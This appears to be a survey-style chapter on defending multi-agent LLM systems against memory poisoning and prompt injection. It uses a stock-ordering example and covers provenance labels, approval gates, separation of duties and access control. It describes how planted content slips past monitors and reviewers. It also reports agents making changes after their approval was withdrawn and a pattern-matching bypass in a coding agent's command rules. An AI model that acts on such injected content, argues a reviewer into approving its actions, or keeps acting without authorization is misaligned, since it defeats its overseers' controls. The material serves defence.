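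In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on hostility. They simulated 200 pairs of online discussions between GPT-4o-mini agents. The only difference within a pair was that the first agent to reply was instructed to be hostile in one discussion and constructive in the other. The later agents had neutral instructions, and each read a running summary of the discussion along with the message it was answering. An automatic classifier scored the text for toxicity from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

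Every summary scored below 0.5, so a monitor using that threshold would have passed them all. Wang and colleagues then compared the messages that followed these apparently clean summaries:

$$\text{gap} = \text{average toxicity after a hostile start} - \text{average toxicity after a neutral start}$$

The averages were 0.141 and 0.001, a gap of 0.140. Some of this gap came from the message each agent was answering. When agents read only the summary, the gap was 0.097.

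Wang and colleagues also report that at least 99% of summaries counted as clean at every threshold they tried, down to 0.03. This is hard to reconcile with the average score of 0.085 they report for summaries of hostile discussions. If 99% of all summaries had scored below 0.03 and none had reached 0.5, that average would have been below 0.04. The result at the usual threshold of 0.5 doesn't conflict with the average.

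Cleaning the text before the model summarized it worked much better than cleaning the summary. When Wang and colleagues rewrote or blocked toxic summaries, a gap of 0.086 to 0.103 remained. When they redacted or rewrote toxic messages first, the gap fell to between 0.0004 and 0.0006. The classifier could detect the insults in the original messages, but a summary such as "the discussion has become heated" contains no insults and still leads the next agent to expect a fight.

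The business should therefore examine a supplier's email before the stock agent condenses it, and keep the original wording with the entry. This check is likely to work less well for false facts than for insults, because a well-written lie about a faulty batch has no offensive words for a classifier to find. The size of the effect also depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 0.015 before any cleaning.

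### Errors along a chain of agents

When several agents work in sequence, each can repeat what it got from the one before. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, tested this with a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, with separate instructions and separate contexts. Wang planted unwanted content, such as a false fact or a biased preference, in the planner alone, and used another model to judge whether each agent's output reflected it. There were 300 runs, including 100 with no checks between the agents:

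| Agent | Runs in which its output reflected the planted content |
|---|---|
| Planner | 40 of 100 |
| Executor | 47 of 100 |
| Specialist | 72 of 100 |
| Validator | 75 of 100 |

The validator, the last agent, had the worst result. In at least 35 runs, its output reflected the planted content although the planner's output had looked clean. An agent can apparently pass on planted content without showing any sign of it in its own answer, so inspecting the planner's output would have missed many of the failures.

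The other 200 runs had a check at every handover between agents. In half of them, the system compared each output with trusted references. In the other half, it looked for anomalies and adjusted its own thresholds.

| Check | Average number of agents affected | Final output affected | At least one agent affected | All four affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.34 | 75% | 78% | 39% |
| Trusted references | 0.74 | 0% | 60% | 0% |
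| Anomaly detection | 0.72 | 4% | 60% | 0% |

Both checks kept nearly all the planted content out of the final output, although at least one agent was still affected in 60% of runs. Wang explains that the planner received the content directly, but this doesn't fit well with the first table, where the planner was affected in only 40 of 100 runs.

Wang acknowledges that the perfect score for trusted references is also an upper bound, because the system created the references before anyone planted anything. A business that already had a trustworthy stock count would not need to ask its stock agent.

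One-way flow doesn't prevent this kind of cascade, because errors can still travel in the permitted direction. If the accounts agent forecasts next month's spending from the order record, the supplier's lie will distort the forecast too. But without a path back, the stock agent can't read the forecast and take it as confirmation that the count of 10 was right. The error can still grow if the stock agent rereads its own entries, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

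Both the pipeline and the main hostility experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In a separate test of 20 models, Wang found that planted content affected between 20% and 100% of answers, with GPT-4o-mini at 69% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 88%. The smallest model had the lowest rate, perhaps because it was bad at following any instructions, but there was no clear trend with size, and newer models were not reliably safer in these tests. The tests don't establish rates for the newest models, and the increase from 40 to 75 along the chain may not hold for them.

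### What provenance and admission checks catch

If the stock record stores the source of each entry, it will list the supplier's email as the source of the count of 10. The purchasing agent, or a person reviewing the order, can then see that the only evidence for the write-off came from a company that profits from the replacement order. Storing sources helps only if someone uses them this way. Chen and colleagues found that marking where records came from changed nothing unless the marks were related to which records were true.

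Lin and colleagues describe a study by Karunanidhi in which plain false statements got past a content screen. Penalizing entries from untrusted sources more heavily could restore accuracy, but it could also exclude legitimate evidence. For example, most supplier emails are true, so a stock agent that ignored them all would miss real deliveries. Some systems use trust labels to restrict what a reader may do with an entry instead of hiding the entry.

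The record also has to trace each claim to its original source. If it lists only the stock agent as the author of the 10, a stranger's claim looks like a trusted colleague's finding. Lin and colleagues discuss other ways a claim can gain undeserved authority, including when a trusted tool repeats it or an attacker fakes corroboration. For instance, the supplier could send the same lie from two email addresses, and a reader that counted sources would mistake them for two independent ones.

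An admission check examines an entry before it enters the record. ConsistencyGate, the filter that Zhang and Li tested, asks a language model five times how strongly the source supports the proposed entry, on a scale from 0 to 1. It admits the entry only if the average is high enough:

$$\frac{s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 + s_5}{5} \geq 0.7$$

The gate checks whether an entry matches its source, so it should catch the error if the stock agent misreads a delivery note for 10 units as 100. It would admit the write-off of 30 units, because that entry matches the supplier's email and the gate can't detect whether a source is dishonest.

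On the 200 short documents, the gate cut the share of false entries from 50% to 1.2% without rejecting any correct ones. Those documents were easy because they stated every fact plainly. Zhang and Li also planted altered facts in two collections of longer conversations, where 34% and 37% of the admitted entries were still false. On one collection, the gate also rejected 42% of the correct facts, mainly because speakers had only implied them or had spread the evidence over many turns. If the gate rejected a real delivery, the stock count would be too low and the purchasing agent would buy too much, as the dishonest supplier wanted.

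In the conversation tests, the gate compared each new claim with the agent's existing memory, which Zhang and Li had already stocked with correct facts. Such a gate can do harm if the existing entries are wrong. When Chen and colleagues added a consistency gate to their mostly false stores, it accepted the falsehood and rejected the corrections, and the false share reached 0.993 with every model. A business that wants to use such a gate should first make sure the record is correct.

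### Contradictions and independent checks

A system can flag an entry that conflicts with something else instead of rejecting it. If a warehouse scanner recorded 40 units this morning and nobody has removed any since, the system should flag a new count of 10. Lin and colleagues describe A-MemGuard, which retrieves related memories, reasons from each separately and treats disagreement between the conclusions as a sign of an attack.

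Flags miss entries that don't contradict anything. The first entry about a new part has nothing to conflict with, and a careful liar can keep a false story consistent. A flag also doesn't show which of the conflicting entries is right. The purchasing agent could still use it to hold back an order until someone resolves the conflict, though this would delay the order needlessly whenever the conflict turned out to be harmless.

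Of these checks, only seeking evidence from outside the original email reliably exposes the supplier's lie. A clerk can inspect the 40 units on the shelf, or the business can ask the manufacturer whether there was a faulty batch.

Asking the same agent to recheck its own answers is a poor substitute. Wang had models do this with the planted content still in context. The share of affected answers stayed at 75% with GPT-4o-mini and rose from 70% to 80% with Claude Sonnet 4, a difference of only two answers in 20. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it fell from 100% to 55%.

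Wang got better results with a fresh session that had not seen the planted content. Across eight models, this reduced the number of affected answers by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. External validation, in which a different model did the checking, left at most 10% of answers affected for seven of the models and 25% for the eighth.

These methods work when the checking model has some basis for judging the answer. A fresh session of almost any model can reject the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon, one of the false facts Wang planted. But it has no way to check how many parts are in the warehouse, and if it reads the supplier's email, it may accept the false claim too.

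Physical checks take time, so the business can't do one for every entry, and their timing matters. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a fixed number of verified records to the stores that began 90% false. Without any verified records, 47% of runs ended mostly false. This fell to 40% when the verified records came last, 33% when they were spread evenly and 20% when they came first. Each group had only 15 runs, but a repeat with 220 gave the same order. An early true record makes up a larger share of what the agent reads next. For the stock record, this favours putting effort into a careful count when the agents start work rather than an audit at the end of the year.

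### Removing a bad entry and its copies

Suppose the clerk inspects the shelf and finds that all 40 units are fine. If only the stock agent can write to the stock record, that agent must have entered the 10, so the business can check its session and find the email. The business then has to correct the count in only one place, and every agent that reads the record afterwards gets 40. Read-only access also prevents the purchasing agent from writing the 10 back from its own notes, as it could in a shared pool.

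If the email stays in the inbox, the stock agent may read it again next week and write off the same 30 units. The business should also mark the claim as false where the agent will see it, or remove the email from the material the agent reads.

Correcting the stock record doesn't change what readers have already copied from it. The purchasing agent may have written in its own notes that the part is unreliable and that extra should be kept in stock. The accounts agent may have raised its forecast. Lin and colleagues list many places where a deleted entry can survive, including conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, general lessons the agent has drawn, and other shared stores. The 10 may also remain in the context of a running session.

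Copies can do as much harm as the original. In one experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, some of an agent's earlier skills were harmful, and it learned new skills from them. Removing the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. The researchers could do this only because they knew which skills came from which, so in a real system each reader has to record the sources of everything it writes.

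A system called LinEra does this automatically. It lists everything the writing agent could see as a source of the new entry, and encrypts the entries in such a way that deleting a source makes everything derived from it unreadable. This is thorough, but it can destroy a great deal of good information. In a test on ten long conversations, with Qwen2.5-7B writing the memories, deleting 1% of the turns had very different effects depending on how much text each summary covered:

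| What each summary covered | Derived memories erased | F1 (out of 100) before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A whole session | 73.0% | 27.8 → 13.8 |
| Four turns | 3.8% | 31.8 → 30.7 |

The business can make clean-up easier by keeping a short note for each delivery instead of a monthly summary of everything, because a false email would then spoil only one note.

Another option is to restore the whole memory as it was before the supplier's email arrived. This removes the false entry and everything agents later derived from it, but also every real delivery the stock agent recorded since. A more selective method traces which entries and actions depended on the bad one, keeps those that have independent support, and has the agents redo the rest. According to Lin and colleagues, this improved recovery and took less work, but some of the errors came back later.

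Changing the records does not cancel the order either. Restoring the purchasing agent's memory to last Monday would make things worse, because its memory would no longer include the order for 30 units, which the supplier would still be shipping. The order record has to keep the purchase, marked as a mistake, and someone has to contact the supplier before the van leaves.

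## Separation of duties: proposing, approving and writing a change

Sometimes a reader notices an error before the owner does. Suppose the stock agent misreads a delivery note for 10 units as 100 and raises the count from 40 to 140. The purchasing agent ordered only 10, so it can detect the error, but it can't change the record. Any way for it to get the count corrected is an influence path from the reader back to the owner. An attacker who has taken over the purchasing agent could use the same path to get a correct count changed.

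The business could remove the path and tolerate errors that only the purchasing agent can see. Or it could keep the path and divide the work of making a correction so that no agent can make one alone.

### Who carries out each step

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may carry out all the steps of a sensitive action. A change to a record has three steps: someone proposes it, someone approves it and someone writes it. Taken literally, the rule only requires that these are not all the same party. The purchasing agent could then propose a new count and approve it, as long as the stock agent typed it in. Most designs therefore also require, for every change $c$,

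$$\text{proposer}(c) \neq \text{approver}(c)$$

Read-only access provides only a small part of the separation of duties. It stops the purchasing agent from writing changes to the record, but the stock agent can still propose, approve and write its own. This is how the supplier's lie about 30 faulty units got into the record.

The condition compares the parties for each change separately, so two clerks can approve each other's proposals without either having a fixed role. To enforce this, the system must record who proposed each change as well as who may approve changes. Nash and Poland, two British security consultants, describe a rule of this kind, which they call dynamic separation of duty. They report that businesses use it and that it can run efficiently, although standard US government security mechanisms couldn't enforce it on their own.

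### The Clark-Wilson model

*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) sets out the best-known model of separation-of-duties controls. According to the University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security*, the paper argues that most businesses care more about the integrity of their data than its secrecy.

The model divides data into two kinds. Constrained data items, such as the stock record, have to stay valid. Unconstrained data items, such as a supplier's email, come from outside and may contain anything. Nobody edits a constrained item directly. Instead, a user runs a transformation procedure, which is a program that someone has certified to take valid data to another valid state. If $V(s)$ means that the data is valid in state $s$, and $T$ is the procedure, then

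$$V(s) \implies V(T(s))$$

This guarantees nothing if the data was wrong to begin with, so the model also has verification procedures that check the present state. A transformation procedure can ensure that the listed quantity equals the opening balance plus all recorded movements and never falls below zero. It can't detect the misread delivery note, because 40 plus 100 is 140. A verification procedure that compares the list with a count of the actual stock would reveal the error.

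The system keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which data. It checks each user's identity, and each procedure logs enough information to reconstruct what it did. The model separates duties in two ways. First, the list has to divide sensitive work between users, so a clerk who may propose a write-off can't also approve it. Second, the person who certifies a procedure may not run it, and only that person may change the list of who may run it. Otherwise, someone could certify a faulty procedure and then use it.

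The hardest rule for language-model agents to meet is that a procedure accepting unconstrained outside data must convert every possible input into valid data or reject it. A short program can do this for a form with a part number and a quantity. Nobody can certify that a language model will do it, because no known method makes one immune to prompt injection. The stock agent should therefore stay outside the procedure. It can read the email and fill in the form, and an ordinary program can then decide whether to change the record.

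A system can break the Clark-Wilson rules and still be sound. Nash and Poland examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions and found that it broke the rules but enforced a sensible policy, including separation of duties.

### Correcting the miscount

The business could handle the wrong count of 140 as follows:

1. The purchasing agent appends a proposal to the stock agent's inbox. The proposal contains the part number, the version of the stock record that the agent read, and the number of the order that looks wrong.
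2. A clerk finds the delivery note for that order in the business's own files. The note says 10, so the clerk approves a correction of −90.
3. The stock agent submits the correction. A small program accepts it if the clerk's approval covers exactly this change and the record is still at the same version, and the count becomes 50.
4. The harness logs the proposal, the approval, the delivery note, and the old and new counts.

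The proposal still lets the purchasing agent influence the stock record, but we can calculate how much. If the business stocks 1,000 parts and a proposal can only name one for rechecking, each proposal carries at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, apart from any information in its timing. The purchasing agent can choose which part the clerk checks but not what the new count will be. If proposals could include a figure, a busy clerk might approve it without checking, and allowing free text would expose the stock agent to prompt injection again.

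A short form has drawbacks too. The purchasing agent can't use it to explain, for example, that the supplier has changed a part number. A hijacked agent could also ask for every part to be rechecked every hour, so the business would need to limit the number of proposals.

### Dividing powers between agents

L3M, Amazon's agent harness, divides duties in many places. Eisenach and colleagues compare this to a memory protection called W^X ("write xor execute"). A program can write to a region of memory or run code from it, but not both, so an attacker who inserts code can't run it. Under two similar rules in L3M, a party that can author an effect may not approve it, and a process that can read private data may not send it out.

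Some of these divisions, such as the rule that no agent sets its own permissions, apply to every L3M agent. An agent that writes a message for another group of agents can't deliver it. An agent may edit a Makefile, which lists the commands for building a program, but only a human can approve it. The approval is a hash of the exact text, so any later edit cancels it.

Other divisions are patterns that developers can choose to use. In one, a private agent can read a project's confidential code but has no network access, while a research agent has network access but can't read the code. The private agent sends the researcher a question and gets back a summary. Let $S$ be the confidential code, $E$ everything the researcher sends out, and $Z$ the public information. If every question is padded to $k$ bytes, the most that can leak is

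$$I(S; E \mid Z) \leq 8k \text{ bits}$$

For a 200-byte question, the bound is 1,600 bits, however many web pages the researcher visits. If the private agent sends more questions, they count towards $k$ too. The bound assumes that the two agents have no other link, such as a shared file or the timing of their messages. L3M doesn't yet limit how much the private agent sends.

Another pattern keeps hostile instructions away from an agent that can act on them. A program gives an untrusted web page to a temporary agent with no permissions, asks it one question and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". The page can take over the temporary agent, but it can affect the main agent only through the choice of answer, which carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits. The stock agent could use a temporary agent to check whether an email reports faulty parts. Instructions hidden in the email would not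 reach the stock agent, but the supplier's lie would still produce a "yes".

Eisenach and colleagues proved properties of some built-in checks but report no attacks on these patterns. They also measured the overhead of L3M's reviewer, a second model that judges risky actions before they run. The reviewer reads the proposed action and the agent's reason for it, then labels the action safe or unsafe. The agent can then go ahead with a safe action, find another way, withdraw, or defend an action the reviewer labeled unsafe. If they still disagree after another round, a human decides.

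The test used 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with three attempts at each. Without review, agents solved 41.7% of tasks at least once. With review, they solved 40.5% or 43.2%, depending on whether the system automatically approved or rejected unresolved actions. The test had too few tasks to tell these results apart. Review roughly doubled the average number of model calls in a successful attempt, from 53 to between 101 and 107. The test didn't measure how many harmful actions the reviewer would catch.

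### What evidence an approver should require

One option is to reject changes that contradict what the system already knows. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a framework called SSGM (Stability and Safety Governed Memory), which places a gate between an agent and its memory. If $M_{\text{core}}$ is a set of protected facts and $\Delta M$ is the proposed update, the gate rejects the update when the two together imply a contradiction:

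$$\Delta M \wedge M_{\text{core}} \models \bot$$

SSGM also keeps an append-only log of the agent's original observations and periodically corrects the working memory against it. Lam and colleagues argue that this limits the gradual distortion caused by repeated summarizing. If each update adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, then 1,000 updates can add up to $1000\varepsilon$. If the system corrects the memory every 20 updates, the limit is $20\varepsilon$ plus whatever error the corrections leave behind. This argument assumes that the corrections work, but if the log contains the supplier's email, correcting the memory against it would restore the email's false claim.

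Lam and colleagues offer a design for SSGM and three hypotheses but no experiments, so nobody knows yet how well it works. They expect the gate to slow down writes and sometimes reject true updates, such as a user's change of address. Much depends on which facts are protected. If "there are 40 units" were one of them, the gate would reject every delivery. "A count can't be negative" is a better choice, but it wouldn't stop the supplier's write-off, because that leaves a count of 10.

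Another approach is to ask where a claim came from. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes a system called TMA-NM, which lets an agent store untrusted claims but restricts what they can cause:

1. When an entry arrives, a monitor labels its origin according to the channel it came through, such as the user, a trusted tool or an outside source. The text of the entry has no effect on the label.
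2. Anything derived from an untrusted entry is also untrusted. This includes the agent's own summaries and the output of a trusted tool that received the entry as input.
3. If an untrusted entry determines a sensitive detail of an action, such as who receives a payment, the system blocks the action unless at least two independent trusted parties confirm that detail or the user has just authorized the exact action.
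4. The system logs each decision in a way that reveals later tampering.

Under this rule, the count of 10 would stay untrusted after the stock agent entered it, because it came from the supplier's email. The purchasing agent could read the count but couldn't order 30 more units based on it alone. The warehouse scanner and the clerk would both have to confirm the shortage, or the business's owner would have to authorize the order. A second email from the supplier wouldn't count as confirmation. The owner's authorization would cover only one order of 30 units, so nobody could reuse it for an order of 300.

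Louck tested the rule on eight models against two kinds of attack. Direct attacks planted a false entry in the agent's memory. Laundered attacks also disguised where the entry came from by having the agent summarize it, having a trusted tool repeat it, or planting several entries that agreed.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
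| Scoring how trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking which entries came from which | 0% | 47% |
| Louck's rule | 0% | 0% |

All four set-ups allowed every legitimate action that had proper confirmation. The zeros in the last row are unsurprising, because the check is a fixed program that never reads the attacker's wording, so the attacks can't succeed if the labels are right. Louck acknowledges that the guarantees depend on correct labels, and a compromised channel would produce wrong ones.

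A test with parts of the system switched off is more informative. Without the origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Without the rule about two trusted parties, attacks still failed, but the agents completed only 77% of legitimate tasks instead of 96%. The labels therefore provide the security, and the confirmations let the agents use true information from outside. Louck does not cover attacks through memory shared by several agents, so the business would also have to make sure the label on the 10 reached the purchasing agent.

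### When an approval has to be valid

An approval can be withdrawn before anyone uses it. Suppose the clerk approves the correction of −90 at 9:00, realizes at 9:01 that it was based on the wrong delivery note, and cancels the approval. The stock agent, which saw the approval at 9:00, submits the correction at 9:02. The count hasn't changed, so a version check passes.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, in which the system rechecks the approval as part of the write. The write goes through only if the approval is still in force and covers this exact change, the facts the approval relied on are still true, any earlier steps are complete, and nobody has cancelled the task that the write belongs to.

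All of this evidence has to belong to the same approval. Suppose the clerk approves a correction when the stock record is at version 7. A delivery moves the record to version 8, so the clerk approves the correction again and then cancels the second approval. Only the approval of version 7 is still in force. A program that checked separately for an active approval and for an approval of version 8 would find both and allow the write, but commit-time authorization refuses it because neither approval meets both conditions.

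Similar mistakes occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for fixed problems in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the user's approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had hidden. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't indicate how common these problems are in general.

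Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice when they lose permission. The agents' instructions said that they could make a change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through each task, the approval or one of its conditions changed. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent made the change anyway.

| Model | No signal | Received a notice | Could check the status |
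|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider refused to answer some of the requests. The three strongest models nearly always stopped when they received a notice. But only GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status on its own in nearly every run, so the clerk can't rely on the stock agent to discover that an approval is no longer in place. When the service checked approvals at the moment of writing, no unauthorized change got through, as the rule guarantees.

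An agent can continue its task after a change is refused. In another test, agents fixed software bugs and then published the fixes. With GPT, Fable and Sonnet, a system that checked only the state of the code published all 12 fixes whose approval had been cancelled. Commit-time authorization blocked all 12, and in 11 of these runs the agent published to a separate test site instead, as its instructions allowed.

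If one service holds the approvals and another holds the stock record, neither can check both at the same instant. Santos-Grueiro's solution is for the approval service to issue a reservation for one exact change. The reservation expires soon after, and the stock service uses it up as it makes the change. If the clerk cancels the approval after the reservation is issued, the write can still go through until the reservation expires.

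### An owner that does as it is told

Splitting up the steps achieves little if the owner writes whatever anyone asks it to. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an example at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which the user had no permission to write to, and the compiler overwrote it because the file was in that same directory.

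*The Confused Deputy* explains that this problem can arise when a program can name something without having permission to use it. The usual remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which the user didn't have.

Capabilities don't fully solve the stock agent's problem. The purchasing agent has no right to make the change it requests, so every correction would fail if the stock agent could use only permissions that the purchasing agent lent it. The stock agent has to use its own permission, so the business has to control the reasons for a write as well as the permission behind it. In the procedure above, the program accepts a correction only if the clerk has approved that exact change, so the stock agent can't make the change on request, even if the purchasing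 agent convinces it.

The clerk could also become a confused deputy. If the proposal linked to a forged delivery note, a careless clerk might approve a false correction, so the clerk should look for the note in the business's own files. The problem involves information flow as well as permission. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, give the first formal definition of a program free of confused-deputy attacks and relate it to the integrity of information flow.

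### Approvers that make the same mistakes

If the business replaces the clerk with a language model, the proposer and the approver may be wrong about the same things. Suppose each makes a mistake in a fraction $p$ of cases, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes. The chance that both are wrong is

$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in 1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure is 10%, and the second model adds cost without catching any of the first's mistakes.

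L3M's reviewer is a smaller model by default, or the same model as the agent if the user hasn't set up a smaller one. In the Terminal-Bench test, the agent was Claude Opus 5 and the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from the same company. Eisenach and colleagues didn't measure how often the two were wrong together, so $\rho$ is unknown.

The reviewer called about two thirds of actions safe at first. When it objected and the agent defended the action, it changed its verdict to safe about nine times in ten. Many of these actions were probably harmless, but a hijacked agent would have the same opportunity to argue. Eisenach and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reason may leave out where a value came from. They treat review as an extra layer of defence and rely on permissions to limit the damage.

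A different model may help, but different evidence matters more. Two models from different companies might both read a blurred delivery note as 100. A simple program that compares the note with the order for 10 would catch the mistake, as would a person counting the items on the shelf. In the original example, the purchasing agent noticed the wrong count because it knew what it had ordered, not because it was better at reading.

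### Approvers that are separate only in name

Two approvers may also depend on the same password or administrator. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) offers a method for finding such cases. It groups components into trust domains, each covering everything under the same control. Two programs with the same administrator usually belong to the same domain, even if they run on different machines.

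The next step is to list every way to bring about the action, including unusual ones such as resetting a password, installing an update or switching off a check. For each, the analyst finds the smallest groups of domains that could carry it out without anyone else's agreement. In the business, the normal way to correct a count might need both the clerk and the stock agent:

$$\{\text{clerk}, \text{stock agent}\}$$

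But if the database administrator can edit the count directly, or can reset the clerk's password and approve a change in the clerk's name, there is also a group of one:

$$\{\text{administrator}\}$$

The business then officially has two approvers, but an attacker needs to take over only the administrator's account. Similarly, Louck's two parties would not be independent if the same person managed both the scanner and the clerk's account.

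Wu and colleagues work for a security company, Havenlon, and apply the method to a model of the company's own protocol. The ordinary procedure needs five trust domains, but replacing a certificate reduces that to three. They don't claim to have found every possible route in a deployed system. Their paper has no experiments and hasn't been peer reviewed, but its main point is a logical one that doesn't depend on measurement.

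The business can respond by having different people control the approvals and the stock record, including the power to reset passwords for each. If a small company has only one administrator, the separation still protects the record from a hijacked agent, but not from the administrator. Wu and colleagues also distinguish the power to cause an action from the power over its official record. Even if one person can change the count, the business can send the log to a service that person doesn't control.

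### Delays

An approval step can delay every correction, but the automatic part rarely causes the delay. Santos-Grueiro's approval checks added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took around 50 milliseconds, and Louck's check took about a millionth of a second.

Conflicts between approvals cause more trouble. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, each with an approval for its current version, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again. When each worker changed a different record and had ten seconds to use its approval, all of them succeeded. The business should therefore tie each approval to the count for one part, so that recording a delivery of screws doesn't cancel an approval to correct the bolt count.

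People are the slowest part of the process, so L3M reduces how often they are needed. It lets agents take actions without review if it can undo them or if a permission already limits their reach. In the Terminal-Bench test, it reviewed only shell commands, which were about a quarter of the agents' actions. Of those commands, 2.4% (about 0.6% of all actions) led to a disagreement that needed a human. Removing the shell eliminated the need for review but reduced the share of tasks the agents solved from 41.7% to 27.0%.

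Lam and colleagues suggest another way to save time, which is to accept a change immediately and check it later. This would suit a note about a supplier's opening hours but not the stock count, because the purchasing agent might spend money before the check took place.

The business could sort corrections by their evidence and their cost. If the delivery notes are electronic, a program could compare each proposed correction with the note and approve it if they match. A write-off based on a supplier's word would have to wait for the clerk. In the meantime, the system could mark the count as disputed, and the purchasing agent could buy only enough parts to last until the clerk checks the shelf.

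## Comparison with access control in conventional software

Businesses used approval steps and spending limits long before they had agents, and enforced them with ordinary access control. Most of these tools work just as well when the program requesting access is a language model. But they only control whether the purchasing agent may read the stock count, not what it does afterwards. Information-flow control, another conventional method, does restrict what happens after the read, but it also blocks a lot of legitimate work.

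### The conventional tools

Butler Lampson's paper *Protection* (1971) describes permissions as a table, the access matrix. Each row is a party that can act, each column is something to protect, and each cell lists what that party may do to it. For the two agents and their records, it could look like this:

| | Stock record | Order record |
|---|---|---|
| Stock agent | read, append, overwrite | nothing |
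| Purchasing agent | read | read, append |

If $M[s, o]$ is the cell for party $s$ and record $o$, the system allows an action $a$ only if that cell lists it:

$$\text{allow}(s, a, o) \iff a \in M[s, o]$$

The purchasing agent can't overwrite old orders, so mistaken purchases stay on record. A developer can also use the matrix to see which agents can influence others. Here the stock agent can influence the purchasing agent, but not the other way around. Adding "read" to the empty cell would let the purchasing agent influence the stock agent as well.

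Most cells in a large access matrix are empty, so real systems usually store it in pieces. An access list is one column of the matrix, kept with the record. The stock record's list would give the stock agent permission to read, append and overwrite, and the purchasing agent permission to read. The list makes it easy to see who can change the stock count.

Unix permissions shorten the list to three entries: the file's owner, one group, and everyone else. The stock agent's account would own the stock file and could read and write it, the purchasing agent's account would be in a group that can only read it, and other accounts would have no access. Write permission covers both appending and overwriting, so making a file append-only requires an extra setting. Deletion depends on permissions for the directory that contains the file. If the purchasing agent can write to that directory, it can usually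 delete the stock file and replace it with its own file of the same name, even though it can't edit the original.

Capabilities store the access matrix by row. Each agent holds a token for each thing it may use, and holding the token grants access. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses this method for files. A program starts with a token for one directory and can narrow it to a file inside, but it can't create a token from text. If a supplier's email mentions the location of the stock file, the purchasing agent can't use that text to open it. The code also follows any shortcuts in the directory and refuses those that lead outside. Capabilities make it easy to list everything an agent can reach, but harder to find every agent that can reach a record, because agents may pass tokens on.

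With roles, an administrator gives permissions to a job instead of a particular agent. If the business runs ten purchasing agents, each can have the role of buyer, and a change to that role's permissions applies to all ten.

Under mandatory access control, which includes Biba's integrity rules, the administrator sets rules that a record's owner can't override. On an ordinary Unix system, the owner of a file can change its permissions, so a supplier's email could lead the stock agent to let everyone write to the count. A mandatory rule would still stop the purchasing agent from writing to it.

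Database grants fit the example better than file permissions. In SQL, the usual language for databases, an administrator can grant SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE separately, which correspond to reading, appending, overwriting and deleting. The purchasing agent's account would get SELECT on the stock table, and SELECT and INSERT on the order table. Many databases can also restrict access to particular rows or columns. But neither agent should log in as the owner of a table, because owners have all four permissions without a grant.

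The closest conventional equivalent of a single-writer record is a service that owns its database. For example, a stock service might hold the only password to its database, so other programs have to send it requests. It can let them read the stock count but not set it. It can also validate changes, such as by rejecting a negative count, as in the Clark-Wilson model. If it accepts changes from any program, it becomes a confused deputy, using its own access to make changes the requester isn't authorized to make.

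### What carries over unchanged

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out design principles that still apply to agents. One principle, least privilege, is that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Another, complete mediation, is that the system should check every access to every object. MemClaw, the memory service that let agents fetch other groups' entries by identifier, violated complete mediation because one of its two routes had no proper check.

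As in conventional software, an agent's access restrictions are enforced outside the program they restrict. If the purchasing agent's account doesn't have permission to write to the stock file, the filesystem blocks the write even if a supplier's email causes the model to attempt it.

A check that interprets the agent's commands is weaker than a file permission. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has rules that compare shell commands with patterns. Zhou and colleagues describe a fault from March 2026 in which the rules checked only the first of several commands joined together, so a forbidden command could run if it came second. An agent can also write a line of Python that opens a forbidden file, and pattern matching can't determine what the Python will do. A file permission would stop both the command and the Python, because each has to open the file.

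Restrictions can also disappear between a policy and the credential that is supposed to carry it out. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system turns this into a credential that permits sending mail, so the mail service correctly accepts a message to Bob. The business would have the same problem if it allowed the purchasing agent to buy only bolts but gave it a credential for placing orders of any kind. The condition to check is

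$$\text{effects the controls allow} \subseteq \text{effects the policy allows}$$

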